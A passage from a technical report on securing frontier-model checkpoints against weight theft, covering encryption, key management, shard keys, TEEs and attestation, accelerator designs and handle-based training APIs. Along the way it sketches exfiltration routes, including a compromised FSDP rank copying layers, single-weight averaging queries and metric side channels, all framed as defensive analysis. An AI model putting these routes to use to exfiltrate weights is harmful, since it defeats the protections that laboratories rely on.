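| Zhu and colleagues, with buffer copying | 1.5 GB/s | 9 s | 37 s |
| LMCache, lower figure | 4 GB/s | 3 s | 14 s |
| LMCache, upper figure | 8 GB/s | 2 s | 7 s |

The shard column applies when only 256 ranks save and each has its own writer. Even 37 seconds of encryption would rarely delay training, because the writer encrypts in the background and can send one chunk to storage while it encrypts the next. At 4 GB/s per core, encrypting 48 saves a day would take about 47 core-hours, spread over at least 32 large servers.

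Encryption hardly increases file size. CryptoTensors adds about 0.25 KB per tensor, or roughly 0.5 GB for the 2 million pieces in the example. On a restart, decrypting a shard at the 5.6 GB/s Zhu and colleagues measured would take about 10 seconds, plus any copying time. Building and running the key service will cost the laboratory far more than the computation for encryption and decryption.

### Losing the keys

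If the laboratory loses the private key, nobody can decrypt the checkpoints, and the next crash ends the run. A $200 million run could depend on a few kilobytes in a key service. Some engineers may reasonably fear losing the key more than theft, since hardware faults and accidental deletions are common.

A running job can survive the loss at first because it still has its state in plaintext. If staff notice before the job crashes, they can give the writers a new public key and save again at once. The next crash may be only hours away, so a separate loader should test every new checkpoint by requesting its keys and decrypting a few chunks from each shard. This test would also catch a writer using the wrong public key.

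Running the key service on several machines protects against hardware faults, but an administrator's mistake can spread to all of them. To guard against that, the checkpoint writers can wrap every intermediate key twice, once for the key service and once for a recovery key whose private half stays offline. Staff could divide that private half among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it, even if they collude. The laboratory could then still recover its weights if two custodians lost their parts.

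A saboteur can make hundreds of checkpoints unreadable in an instant by deleting their encryption key, whereas deleting the checkpoints themselves takes longer and is more likely to attract attention. The service should therefore require two people to approve a key deletion and then wait several days before carrying it out.

A laboratory that changes to a new key pair each week can later delete an old private key to make that week's checkpoints unreadable, including copies that nobody remembers making. This works only if the recovery key changes on the same schedule and the custodians also destroy their parts of the old one. Every backup of a key makes accidental loss less likely, but gives a thief another target and makes deliberate deletion harder to complete.

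## What sharding hides and what separate shard keys add

Even if the checkpoint is encrypted, one loader can still decrypt all of it. The training job spreads the model over many machines, so a thief who breaks into one machine might get only that machine's part, depending on how the job divides the model and which keys each machine can obtain.

### What one rank or host holds

In the running example, a rank stores 1/256 of the state, or 54.7 GB, of which 7.8 GB is bf16 weights. A host with eight ranks stores 1/32, or 437 GB. A thief who breaks into the right 32 hosts gets the full state. Because the job keeps 32 copies of each part, a thief who breaks into hosts at random would need about 120 of the 1,024 on average to collect every part.

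These fractions cover only what a rank stores. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the main ways to divide a model, which differ in what the ranks send each other. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them.

| Method | What one rank stores | What it receives from other ranks |
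|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients |
| Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) | A part of every layer | The rest of each layer's weights, and gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results |
| Pipeline parallelism | Several whole layers | Results from neighboring layers |
| Expert parallelism | Several whole experts and a copy of the router | Intermediate values for the text its experts process |

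With FSDP, a rank collects each layer's full weights shortly before it uses them, so all 2 TB of bf16 weights pass through every rank in the group in each training step. A compromised rank could copy one layer per step until it had the whole model, and nothing unusual would appear on the other ranks.

Combining sharding with other ways of splitting a model may not hide more of the weights from each machine. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced this kind of sharding, gives two ways to fit a trillion parameters on 1,024 GPUs. The first shards the model across all the GPUs, and the second splits it 16 ways inside each machine and shards each slice across 64 machines. Either way, each GPU stores 1/1,024 of the model. In the second layout, only 1/16 of the weights pass through each GPU, but every machine has GPUs working on all 16 slices, so the whole model still passes through every machine.

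The example run could avoid this with 8-way tensor parallelism inside each host and 32 pipeline stages across hosts. If the model had 96 layers, each host would store three complete layers and never receive the others. The figures below assume this more favorable layout.

In practice, one host's share of the model can be much larger than 1/32. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean company SKT trained A.X K2 on 64 hosts of eight GPUs, with eight pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism. Each stage's experts were spread over the eight GPUs of a single host. One host could therefore hold about an eighth of the model, and eight hosts, one from each stage, could hold all of it.

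### Why ordinary training removes the limit

A compromised package runs on every rank, so it reaches all 256 parts at once and can gather them or send each one out separately. The ranks also usually share one checkpoint directory and one storage role, so even a single compromised rank can open the other 255 files.

Sharding therefore limits a theft only when the attacker controls a few machines but not the code that every machine runs. For example, the attacker might have tampered with a server before delivery, or might be an administrator who can log in to one host.

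### What part of a model is worth

No published test appears to measure what a thief could do with 1/32 of a frontier model. Related experiments are small, and their results are mixed.

*Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) hid some of the weights of small image classifiers and let an attacker fill the gaps with guesses, such as zeros or random values. With 10% of the weights hidden, the attacker's best accuracy on one task was about 44%, against nearly 80% for the full model. With more than 20% hidden, the remaining weights gave the attacker no significant advantage.

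Retraining is a stronger attack than guessing. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) reset protected weights in the language model Llama-3-8B and trained replacements to imitate the original's outputs. The repaired model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 257, compared with 12.7 for the original. This attempt failed, but a state could spend far more on retraining than a research group could.

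In *When Attention Collapses* (2024), smaller models started from the early layers of a larger one. At the scale of GPT-2, they learned faster than usual and matched the larger model's loss with fewer layers. A thief with a few complete layers might likewise save some of the cost of training a substitute.

One host's part of the example model would thus not run, but it may still be worth something, and it would reveal the design of its layers. A thief with 31 of the 32 parts would be much better off, because only three layers would be missing and the thief could plausibly train replacements.

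### Model shards and secret shares

Cryptographic secret sharing also divides something into parts, but too few parts reveal nothing at all. In the scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the starting value of a random curve, and each share is one point on it. For a scheme in which any two of three shares suffice, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, the random slope is 3, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11:

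f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 11), so f(1) = 8, f(2) = 0, f(3) = 3

Someone who knows only f(1) = 8 learns nothing about the secret, because every secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one slope that gives 8. A second share determines the slope and therefore the secret. If three shares are needed, the scheme uses a curve with an x² term, and so on.

A model shard has no such protection, since its numbers are the weights. Secret sharing would be impractical for the weights because each share is as large as the secret. Sharing the 14 TB among 256 ranks would give every rank 14 TB, or about 3,600 TB in total. The ranks would also have to train on shares without combining them, and Zhu and colleagues note that methods for computing this way are too slow for large language models.

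### Separate shard keys

A laboratory can at least divide access to the stored checkpoint the same way the running job divides the weights among hosts. Each writer already protects its data keys with its own intermediate key. The key service would record which host holds which part and let each host's isolated loader unwrap only that host's eight intermediate keys. An attacker who took over a host, including its loader, could then decrypt only the 437 GB that the host already has in memory. If every loader could unwrap the whole job's keys, the same attacker could decrypt all 14 TB.

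The 32 ranks that hold copies of the same part would share that part's key. Small tensors that many ranks hold, such as router weights, could use a common key.

A laboratory with separate shard keys would have to ban some convenient loading methods from the protected run, including two in PyTorch. In one, rank 0 receives the full state and broadcasts the tensors to the other ranks. The other, a reader for older single-file checkpoints, also reads everything on one rank.

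The key service also has to record which part each host has held. The example job restarts about once a day. If the scheduler assigned the 32 parts at random each time, a single compromised host would have held every part after about 130 restarts, or a little over four months. The service should therefore keep each host on the same part, or refuse keys to a host that has already held a different one.

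Parts collected over four months would come from different stages of training and might not work together. Parts from neighboring checkpoints probably would, at least late in a run. SKT averaged the last six checkpoints of A.X K2 and got a model better than any of the six, so their weights must have been close.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to make parts from different times incompatible. Their setting is a model that many strangers train together, where an attacker can keep rejoining under new names to collect every stage. At intervals, two neighboring stages agree on a random invertible matrix T. One stage multiplies its output weights V by T, and the next multiplies its input weights U by the inverse:

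(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

The change leaves the model's output the same, but a stage copied before it no longer fits a neighboring stage copied well after it. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, combining such mismatched stages produced a model about as bad as an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch. That figure applies only to deliberately mismatched stages, not to ordinary shards.

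The changes added 1.6% to training time in models the size of GPT-2. Long and colleagues trained with the Muon optimizer, and their training method covers only optimizers that keep just an average of the gradients. Adam, which the example run uses, also keeps an average of the squared gradients, so the run could not use the method without changes. The method also would not stop a thief who obtained all the parts at the same moment.

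### Resharding encrypted checkpoints

Separate keys work well as long as the layout stays the same. Suppose the 4×4 matrix from the loading example is saved with one file and one key per row, then split by columns across two new ranks. Each rank needs part of every row, so it gets all four keys and can decrypt all sixteen numbers.

**Finer chunks.** The writers could encrypt the two halves of each row separately, which makes eight keys:

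| Saved file | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| File 0 | 1, 2 (key 0L) | 3, 4 (key 0R) |
| File 1 | 5, 6 (key 1L) | 7, 8 (key 1R) |
| File 2 | 9, 10 (key 2L) | 11, 12 (key 2R) |
| File 3 | 13, 14 (key 3L) | 15, 16 (key 3R) |

For a split by columns, new rank 0 gets the four left keys and new rank 1 gets the four right keys. For a split by rows, each rank gets both keys for each of its two files. In both cases, neither rank can read more than its share.

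In a real checkpoint, the chunks should be square tiles. If a matrix is 16,384 numbers wide, a 2 MiB chunk of its bf16 values in normal file order covers 64 complete rows, so any rank that needs only some of the columns has to open every chunk. A tile of 1,024 × 1,024 values also takes 2 MiB, and the matrix can then be split exactly at any multiple of 1,024. The bf16 weights would need about a million tiles, and the whole checkpoint nearly 7 million.

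Some sharding layouts still don't line up with tile boundaries. NVIDIA's version of FSDP joins all the parameters in a module into one long list and splits it wherever suits its communication buffers. If a split falls inside a tile, the ranks on both sides get the key to the whole tile.

The key service would hand out tile keys according to the load plan. Researchers can replace PyTorch's planner, and a malicious replacement could list every tile for every rank, so the plan should come from the scheduler or another approved program. The service should also check how much each host receives in total, including under earlier layouts, because a rank that first held the top two rows of the small matrix and later its left two columns has received twelve of the sixteen numbers.

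Alternatively, a trusted, isolated resharding service could decrypt the old checkpoint, rearrange it and send each loader only its part over an encrypted connection. The files would then need no special chunks, and loaders would never receive keys for data they should not have. But the service can read the entire model, so it must be protected as carefully as the key service. Speed is a smaller problem. One server with a 200-gigabit connection could pass on 14 TB in a little over nine minutes, and 32 servers could do it in about 18 seconds, if the store could keep up.

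**Re-encryption after each change.** A laboratory could also convert the checkpoint once and store it again, encrypted with keys that match the new layout. A program still has to decrypt the whole checkpoint, but it needs the ability to do so only during the conversion. Wan and colleagues measured separate conversion jobs for resumed pre-training, which took 31 minutes on average without encryption. If the example's 8,192 accelerators waited that long, they would lose more than 4,200 accelerator-hours.

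Re-encryption suits rare, planned changes, such as the one described in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), where a 73-day run grew from 1,024 to 1,536 GPUs after several days. The laboratory would have to convert only the checkpoint it loaded into the new layout, plus any older ones it wanted to use again, because later saves would use the new keys automatically.

The trusted service seems the best general choice of the three. With finer chunks, no single program gets the whole model, but much of the risk moves to the program that writes the plans.

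Some jobs that combine checkpoints don't need resharding. SKT averaged its six checkpoints shard by shard. With separate shard keys, each loader could average its own shard if the key service let it open that shard in all six checkpoints instead of one.

### Threshold control of the wrapping key

Secret sharing is impractical for terabytes of weights but easy for a 32-byte key. A laboratory could split the key among five key services, each with different administrators, so that any three could approve a load but fewer could not decrypt anything.

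The simplest way is to split the private wrapping key among them, as with the offline recovery key. But anyone who combines three shares then holds the whole key and can open every checkpoint protected by it, so this method is a poor fit for a job that restarts every day.

In threshold decryption, each service keeps its share of the private key and uses it to compute a partial answer for one wrapped key. The loader combines three partial answers to recover only that key, so the private key never has to exist in one place. This requires a public-key scheme that has a threshold version, and threshold versions of quantum-resistant schemes are less mature.

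A more conventional design splits the intermediate keys instead. At each save, a writer splits its intermediate key into five shares and encrypts each with a different service's public key. The loader has three services decrypt their shares, then rebuilds the intermediate key, which it needs anyway. With one intermediate key per writer, a checkpoint has 1,280 encrypted shares, and loading one full copy takes 768 requests. The design doesn't require a particular public-key scheme, and loading still works with two services down.

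Threshold control requires a set number of services to approve before a loader gets a key. Using a separate key for each shard adds a different protection by limiting how much of the model each key can decrypt.

The five services also have to be independent in practice. If they all run the same software, one flaw may compromise all of them. If they all rely on the same scheduler to identify which hosts belong to a run, an attacker who controls the scheduler can get three approvals as easily as one.

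### When one host is compromised

The table shows what an attacker could decrypt or read if they had access to the encrypted files.

| What the attacker controls | Every loader can open the whole checkpoint | Separate shard keys |
|---|---|---|
| One training host and its loader | 14 TB | 437 GB |
| 32 suitable training hosts | 14 TB | 14 TB |
| Research code on every rank | All live weights | All live weights |
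| One of two evaluation servers and its loader | 2 TB | 1 TB |
| One training host in an FSDP run | 14 TB | 437 GB from the files, and all 2 TB of bf16 weights from memory |

Separate shard keys make a large difference only in the first row. They help less with evaluation because an evaluation job spreads the model over far fewer hosts. Evaluations made up 57% of the layout changes that Wan and colleagues counted, so separate keys would give little protection to most loads that change the layout.

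Separate keys add little overhead to restarts in an unchanged layout. The intermediate keys already exist, and the key service needs only a list of which host may open which part. The list must stay correct when a spare host replaces a broken one, because a mistake would leave the whole job waiting. Layout changes add more overhead because each needs a trusted service, a conversion or a carefully checked plan.

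A lab should probably use separate shard keys for routine restarts and a resharding service for layout changes if its layout keeps each shard of the weights on its own hosts. If it trains with FSDP across the whole group, it would do better to work on keeping research code away from the live weights.

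## Encrypting checkpoints inside protected hardware

The isolated writer keeps plaintext weights and data keys in ordinary host memory while it works. Anyone who controls the host's operating system, or the hypervisor that runs its virtual machines, can read them. Some processors can hide a program's memory from the host, and a few experimental accelerators can encrypt a checkpoint before it leaves the chip. These features protect the weights from a compromised host, but research code usually runs inside the protected area, where it can still read them.

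### TEEs and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds on CPUs. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Most TEEs encrypt data on its way to the memory chips, so someone who taps the wires gets only ciphertext.

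A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses attestation to prove to a key service on another machine that it is genuine and to show which program it is running. The hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the code it loads and signs a report containing the measurement. The signing key derives from a secret inside the chip, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key.

In the accelerator that Vaswani and colleagues describe, a security chip generates a secret at first boot and never reveals it, even to the manufacturer. At every later boot, the chip derives its signing keys from that secret and from measurements of its firmware, so altering the firmware changes the keys.

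### Releasing keys to measured code

The key service can use these reports to decide who may open a checkpoint:

1. The service sends the loader a random number.
2. The loader creates a temporary key pair inside the TEE. The hardware signs a report with the measurement, the random number and the temporary public key.
3. The service checks the signature, the firmware version and the measurement against a list of approved programs. It also checks that this run may open this checkpoint.
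4. The service unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key.
5. The loader decrypts the data key inside the TEE.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The report has to include the public key because a compromised host could otherwise forward a genuine report and ask for the data key to be encrypted with the host's own public key.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a similar exchange for sending private prompts to a model in the cloud. It uses a new key for every session, so someone who later steals a long-term key cannot decrypt earlier conversations. A checkpoint loader needs the same property, because an attacker may have recorded months of key releases. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a version for finished models that Red Hat and the company Tinfoil are working on, in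 which attested enclaves load weights from encrypted container images.

Encrypting a checkpoint with a public key requires no secret, but the writer also signs its checkpoints, which requires a private key. The service should release that signing key only to the measured writer.

Attestation adds a way for a restart to fail. If every CPU and accelerator in the running example has to produce a report, the service checks 9,216 reports at each restart. If a firmware update reaches some hosts before the laboratory has approved its measurement, those hosts get no keys and the whole job waits. The laboratory therefore has to approve the new measurement before the update. It also has to withdraw the old one soon afterwards, because otherwise an attacker can reinstall firmware with a known flaw and still get keys.

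### Designs that trust the CPU

*Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) is an early system that trains small image classifiers entirely inside an SGX enclave. During training, the enclave keeps an encrypted copy of the model in persistent memory, which retains its contents when the power fails. After a crash, a new enclave decrypts the copy and resumes training. Saving was 3.2 times faster than with checkpoints on disk, and restoring was 3.7 times faster.

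Code inside an SGX enclave cannot call the operating system directly, so Yuhala and colleagues split their software in two. Untrusted helper code sets up the persistent memory, and the enclave does the training and encryption. Splitting the libraries by hand cut the trusted code by about 44%.

Plinius could not have scaled to a modern language model. Enclaves on the processors of the time had 93.5 MB of usable protected memory, and one rank's 54.7 GB shard in the running example is nearly 600 times larger. The CPU would also have had to do all the arithmetic.

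Anthropic describes two ways to protect the accelerators that a large model needs. The accelerator can have its own TEE support, or a CPU enclave can extend its protection to the accelerator. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode but still depend on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Vaswani and colleagues explain that the GPU driver runs inside that virtual machine, checks the GPU's attestation, and sets up an encrypted channel.

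Saving a checkpoint on such a system encrypts the weights twice. The GPU encrypts each tensor and puts it in a staging area that the host can read. The virtual machine copies the tensor into private memory and decrypts it. The checkpoint writer then encrypts it again with a data key and sends it to the store. The host can read only ciphertext, but the operating system, driver, PyTorch and training script inside the virtual machine can all access the plaintext.

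The channel's keys are lost when the driver stops. According to NVIDIA, the GPU will not open a new channel until a reset has erased its memory. A driver crash would therefore erase the part of the model held on that GPU and force the job to reload a checkpoint.

Workshop Labs uses TEEs for Silo, a system that fine-tunes open models on customers' private data. Tinfoil (2026), which sells the TEE service that Silo runs on, says the data enters the enclave encrypted, training happens inside, and the resulting weights "never leave". Workshop Labs says it encrypts the weights and uploads them, so Tinfoil presumably means that they never leave in plaintext.

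Silo is a post-training system that starts from a public model, so, unlike at a frontier laboratory, only the changes made by fine-tuning are secret. Its main purpose is to stop its operator, Workshop Labs, from reading customers' data. A laboratory training its own model also has to guard against the training code.

### Encryption on the accelerator: ITX

ITX is a set of experimental security features that Microsoft and Graphcore, a maker of AI chips, built into Graphcore's GC200 processor. The features let the processor train a model without trusting the host's CPU, and they take up less than 1% of the processor. The GC200 has 1,472 small cores, called tiles, each with its own memory, about 900 MB in total. A separate security chip on the board manages the keys.

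The model's developer first compiles the training script on a trusted machine. The compiler assigns each part of the model to a tile, schedules data movement, and writes a manifest containing the job's transfers and a hash of the compiled program. The security chip then puts the processor into a trusted mode, in which the host cannot read the processor's memory or change its settings. The chip issues an attestation report covering the settings and the manifest, and the owners of the model and data send their keys only if they accept the report. The processor can leave trusted mode only through a reset that erases its memory and keys.

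When a save is due, each tile writes its own part of the weights. Encryption engines between the tiles and the host encrypt this data with AES-GCM as it leaves, fast enough to keep up with the 32 GB per second connection. The host receives the checkpoint in frames of up to 1,024 bytes, each with its own nonce and a 16-byte tag. The nonce has these parts:

| Part of the nonce | Meaning |
|---|---|
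| Type | The frame belongs to a checkpoint |
| Epoch | How many times the job has resumed from a checkpoint |
| Checkpoint number | How many checkpoints the job has saved in this epoch |
| Device and tile | Which tile wrote the frame |
| Frame index | The frame's position in that tile's data |

When the job resumes, every tile computes the nonces it should receive and compares them with those in the frames. The engines check only that each frame is authentic. The tile's comparison stops the host from swapping two frames or giving one tile another tile's weights.

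Each epoch also has its own key, which protects against an awkward kind of nonce reuse. Suppose a job crashes after save 5, and the host resumes it twice from save 4. Both resumed jobs have the same epoch number, so they produce the same nonces, perhaps for different weights. ITX avoids a repeat because every party to the job supplies a secret random number for each run, and the security chip derives the checkpoint key from all of them:

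k = KDF(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Each party to a training run supplies a secret number, and a key derivation function (KDF) turns these numbers into a key. The key is new if at least one of the numbers is new. To read an earlier checkpoint, the parties also supply their numbers from the run that saved it. A laboratory training alone would be the only party, so its key service would have to issue a new number for every run.

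The small frames would add about 450 GB to the example's 14 TB checkpoint, because nonces and tags use 32 of every 1,024 bytes.

ITX does not check that the host has supplied the latest checkpoint. Vaswani and colleagues leave this check out of scope because it would require trusted storage that survives a restart. However, the attestation report includes the epoch and checkpoint number from which the job will resume, so the key service could compare them with its record of the latest save.

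The prototype implements only part of the design. Its software runs on only one processor and does not yet support secure resumption, so it can write encrypted checkpoints but not safely restart from them. The code that loads a program onto the tiles does not check the program's hash after decrypting it. Links between processors are unencrypted. The security chip is a separate component, so someone with physical access to the board could intercept the keys it sends to the processor. Vaswani and colleagues say that a later processor could fix the last two problems by encrypting the links and including the security functions on the same chip.

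ITX was tested by training three image classifiers of different sizes. The largest took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. For the smallest, the overhead was 58%. Nearly all of that came from starting and ending the TEE, and only 4% of it came from encryption during training. Starting and ending the TEE takes a fixed amount of time, so it would add very little to a run that lasts weeks. But the example's state would fill the on-chip memory of more than 15,000 of these processors, and a test on one processor cannot measure how much the encrypted links between them would slow training.

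### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators in a weight enclave to work much as ITX does. Data should arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator should decrypt it. The accelerator has to block the host from the memory involved before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting any data for export before it lets the host read that memory again. The accelerator controls these rules, and even a host administrator cannot override them.

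PyTorch's usual save would break this requirement by copying the unencrypted shard to host memory. The accelerator would have to encrypt the tensors first, so the checkpoint library would receive bytes it cannot interpret. The library could still name and store the pieces, but it could not convert them to another number format or split them for a new layout.

The draft also requires each accelerator to have protected key storage and an identity key from the factory, and to encrypt all traffic to other accelerators. Tamper protection has to cover everywhere plaintext exists, including the compute cores and accelerator memory. A laboratory should test a sample of chips on delivery to check that they block the host and reject unsigned code.

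Thiergart and colleagues find NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs inadequate. The GPUs rely on a CPU TEE to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in the CPU or the virtual machine could expose the weights on the GPU. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, but the adversary in the draft may well have physical access to the hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI accelerators, a promising alternative. Ascend-CC treats the entire host as untrusted. The accelerator controls its own memory isolation, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. A laboratory cannot add features like these to chips it has already bought, so they advise working with manufacturers during chip design, years before the hardware is needed.

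### Measured costs on current GPUs

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) published what they believe are the first public benchmarks of confidential mode on Blackwell. They fine-tuned models on single eight-GPU machines, comparing runs with both the GPUs' confidential mode and Intel's TDX on to runs with both off.

| Model | GPUs | Training method | Throughput lost |
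|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | H200 (Hopper) | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | H200 (Hopper) | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | B300 (Blackwell) | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | B300 (Blackwell) | LoRA | 29.7% |

Confidential mode slows down the commands and data that pass between the CPU and GPU but barely affects the arithmetic. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, slows down more than training the whole model because each step involves less arithmetic but much of the same communication.

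Full fine-tuning is the closer match to the example run. If that run lost 18–21% of its throughput, it would need about 1,800 to 2,200 more accelerators to finish on time. Pre-training could lose less if its steps contain more arithmetic, or lose more if 1,024 hosts have to encrypt the traffic between them. Verma and Drean tested neither case.

These measurements don't include a checkpoint save either, but they allow a rough estimate of how long one would take. Fast transfers from CPU to GPU normally use pinned memory, which the host locks in place so that the GPU can read it directly. In confidential mode on a B300, these transfers slowed from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. Transfers through ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB per second, which made them faster than pinned transfers.

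A save moves data in the opposite direction, from the GPU to the host. If speeds are similar, copying a 54.7 GB shard would take 5–14 seconds through pinned memory, or just under 4 seconds through ordinary memory, compared with about 1 second without protection. With 48 saves a day, even 14-second pauses would total about 11 minutes, or less than 1% of the day. The pauses could be longer because all eight GPUs depend on the same CPU to encrypt their transfers.

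In confidential mode, a copy that would normally run in the background can also block the program that requested it. Some inference software avoids this by running the copy in another thread. A training job could do the same and overlap the copy with the next step's forward and backward passes, but the copy must finish before the optimizer updates the weights.

In confidential mode, Hopper GPUs send data to each other unencrypted, which would violate the SL5 draft. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this data and keep about 89% of normal bandwidth on large transfers. However, they can't use the feature that lets the network switch add up numbers from several GPUs, because the switch is no longer trusted with plaintext.

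Tinfoil sells confidential computing, and Verma is its chief executive, so the company has an interest in showing low overhead. The results are unflattering enough to be fairly believable, though each training figure rests on one run per mode. They are hard to check against other work because Verma and Drean found earlier public tests only for Hopper, mostly with a single GPU. Verma and Drean also note that NVIDIA claims "nearly identical throughput" for Blackwell without publishing the measurements. NVIDIA does acknowledge in its advice on inference that confidential mode delays commands to the GPU and reduces transfer bandwidth.

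The overhead will probably fall because newer hardware can encrypt data at the edge of the device, so the data would no longer have to pass through the staging area. But Verma and Drean say that the Linux kernel and other software still need to support this.

### Research code inside the TEE

The main objection to using a TEE for checkpoints is that it protects the weights from the host but not from the training script, which runs inside the TEE with all its Python packages and reads the weights in plaintext. Attestation doesn't help much because, like code signing, it can't make up for a poor code review. If reviewers approve a package that contains a back door, attestation will still succeed.

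Frequent edits make the problem worse, because each one changes the measurement. If the key service approves new measurements automatically, it will also approve those of malicious code, so a person would have to review every edit. Measurements taken at startup also miss code loaded later, such as instructions hidden in a pickle file.

ITX also fails to protect the weights from a malicious training script. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the script is trustworthy, just as Yuhala and colleagues assume that the enclave's code is correct and does not leak on purpose. In ITX, the program on each tile marks which outgoing data the engines should encrypt, and unmarked data passes through unchanged. A malicious script could therefore send the weights to the host in plaintext while the attestation report remained accurate.

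One answer is to put a sandbox inside the TEE. Chiron, a research system from 2018, runs a company's secret training code on customers' private data. An SGX enclave hides the data from the company, and a sandbox inside the enclave stops the code from sending the data out. CITADEL++, a more recent system, combines protected virtual machines with operating-system sandboxing for training code that may be malicious. Both systems mainly protect private training data, but a sandbox can confine weights in the same way.

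For checkpoints, the sandbox would give the training code access to the accelerator and the writer's one-way buffer, but not to the network or storage. The code also has to report measurements such as the model's error, and it could hide stolen data in them. If the whole job could report 1,000 bytes per ten-second step, leaking 2 TB would take more than 600 years. An encryption key would fit in a single report, though, so the code must never hold one.

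The sandbox has to withstand attacks from the training code inside it. That code sends commands to the GPU through a large and complicated driver, and a flaw in the driver might let the code escape into the rest of the virtual machine. All of the virtual machine's traffic passes through the host, so an attacker who controlled both the host and the training code could then copy the weights out. The bandwidth limit at the edge of the weight enclave would still apply.

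TEEs also make training harder to debug, as Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Anthropic notes that TEEs disable breakpoints, execution traces and performance counters, which engineers use to find faults. A laboratory could find ordinary programming errors by running the same code on an unprotected machine with a small model whose weights are not secret, but some faults appear only with the full model on thousands of accelerators. The slowdown is also greater for exploratory work. Production software can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it with one command, whereas researchers who want to inspect intermediate values often have to send each operation separately. In Verma and Drean's inference tests, sending operations separately added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

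### Leaving research code on the host

Another option is an accelerator that trusts nothing on the host. Research code could then run on the host and tell the accelerator which operations to perform, without being able to read the weights. Ordinary PyTorch already works partly this way, since the Python program sends commands and the GPU does most of the arithmetic, but this accelerator would accept only signed operations and would encrypt every checkpoint before the host received it.

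A program can combine harmless operations into a harmful one. For example, an accelerator might let the host request the average of any part of a tensor, which is useful for monitoring training. The host could then request the average of a single element and get that weight exactly. Verma and Drean measured 55 microseconds to launch an operation on a B300 in confidential mode and wait for it to finish. At that rate, all 8,192 accelerators together could answer a trillion such requests, enough to read a trillion weights, in about two hours.

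The accelerator therefore has to restrict sequences of operations as well as individual ones. Ascend-CC's firmware does this by checking the order of operations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining several steps into one larger operation and verifying that it cannot leak data, either by itself or together with other operations. This alternative needs no help from the chip's manufacturer. In the example, the accelerator might offer only the average of a whole layer.

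Researchers could still change the learning rate, the mixture of training data or the time of the next save without a new security review. A new kind of layer or optimizer would need new accelerator code, which somebody would have to review and sign. How much this slows research depends on how often people need such code.

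## Letting research code use checkpoints without reading them

A laboratory can get a similar separation without new chips by keeping the weights in a service and running research code on other machines. The code sends requests to the service to train on a batch of data, save, load, branch, evaluate or delete, and the service returns small results. When the code saves a checkpoint, it receives a checkpoint handle, an identifier it can use in later requests, while the tensors stay in the service.

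A file path also identifies a checkpoint, but any process that can open the path can read the contents. With a handle, the service decides which operations each job may perform. For example, it could let an evaluation job send prompts to a checkpoint but not train or delete it. The service would still need isolated writers and a key service, and it could run in a TEE.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes something similar. To limit how many people can access model weights on their own authority, it suggests interfaces that support standard machine-learning work and that the developer can then harden against attack.

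### Tinker's calls

The best public example is Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched as a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Thinking Machines built it to spare customers the work of running a GPU cluster, not to hide the weights, which anyone can download. The customer's script runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the models range from 1 billion to over 1 trillion parameters, and the service trains only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights.

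| Request | Tinker's call | What the script gets |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a batch | `forward_backward`, then `optim_step` | The loss and other outputs, then confirmation of the update |
| Save for resuming | `save_state` | A handle |
| Resume or branch | `create_training_client_from_state`, with or without optimizer state | A client for a new training run |
| Save for evaluation | `save_weights_for_sampler` | A handle |
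| Evaluate | `sample` or `compute_logprobs` | Text tokens or log probabilities |
| Delete | `tinker checkpoint delete` | Confirmation |

A handle in Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* is a short path containing the run's identifier, the kind of checkpoint and a name such as `step-100`.

Researchers often want to change the loss, the formula that scores a model's outputs during training. Tinker lets them do this without running their code beside the weights. As Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains, the server first returns the log probability ℓ that the model gave each target token. The researcher's computer calculates the loss L and its derivative g with respect to each log probability, then sends the derivatives back. The server trains on a simpler loss with the same gradient:

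S = Σ gᵢℓᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ

Suppose the loss is ℓ², where ℓ is the token's log probability, and the model gave ℓ = −2. The derivative with respect to ℓ is 2ℓ = −4, so the server uses the loss S = −4ℓ instead. A small change in any weight w changes both losses at the rate −4 × ∂ℓ/∂w, so training takes the same step with either. The extra pass through the model increases the computation by half and can triple the time.

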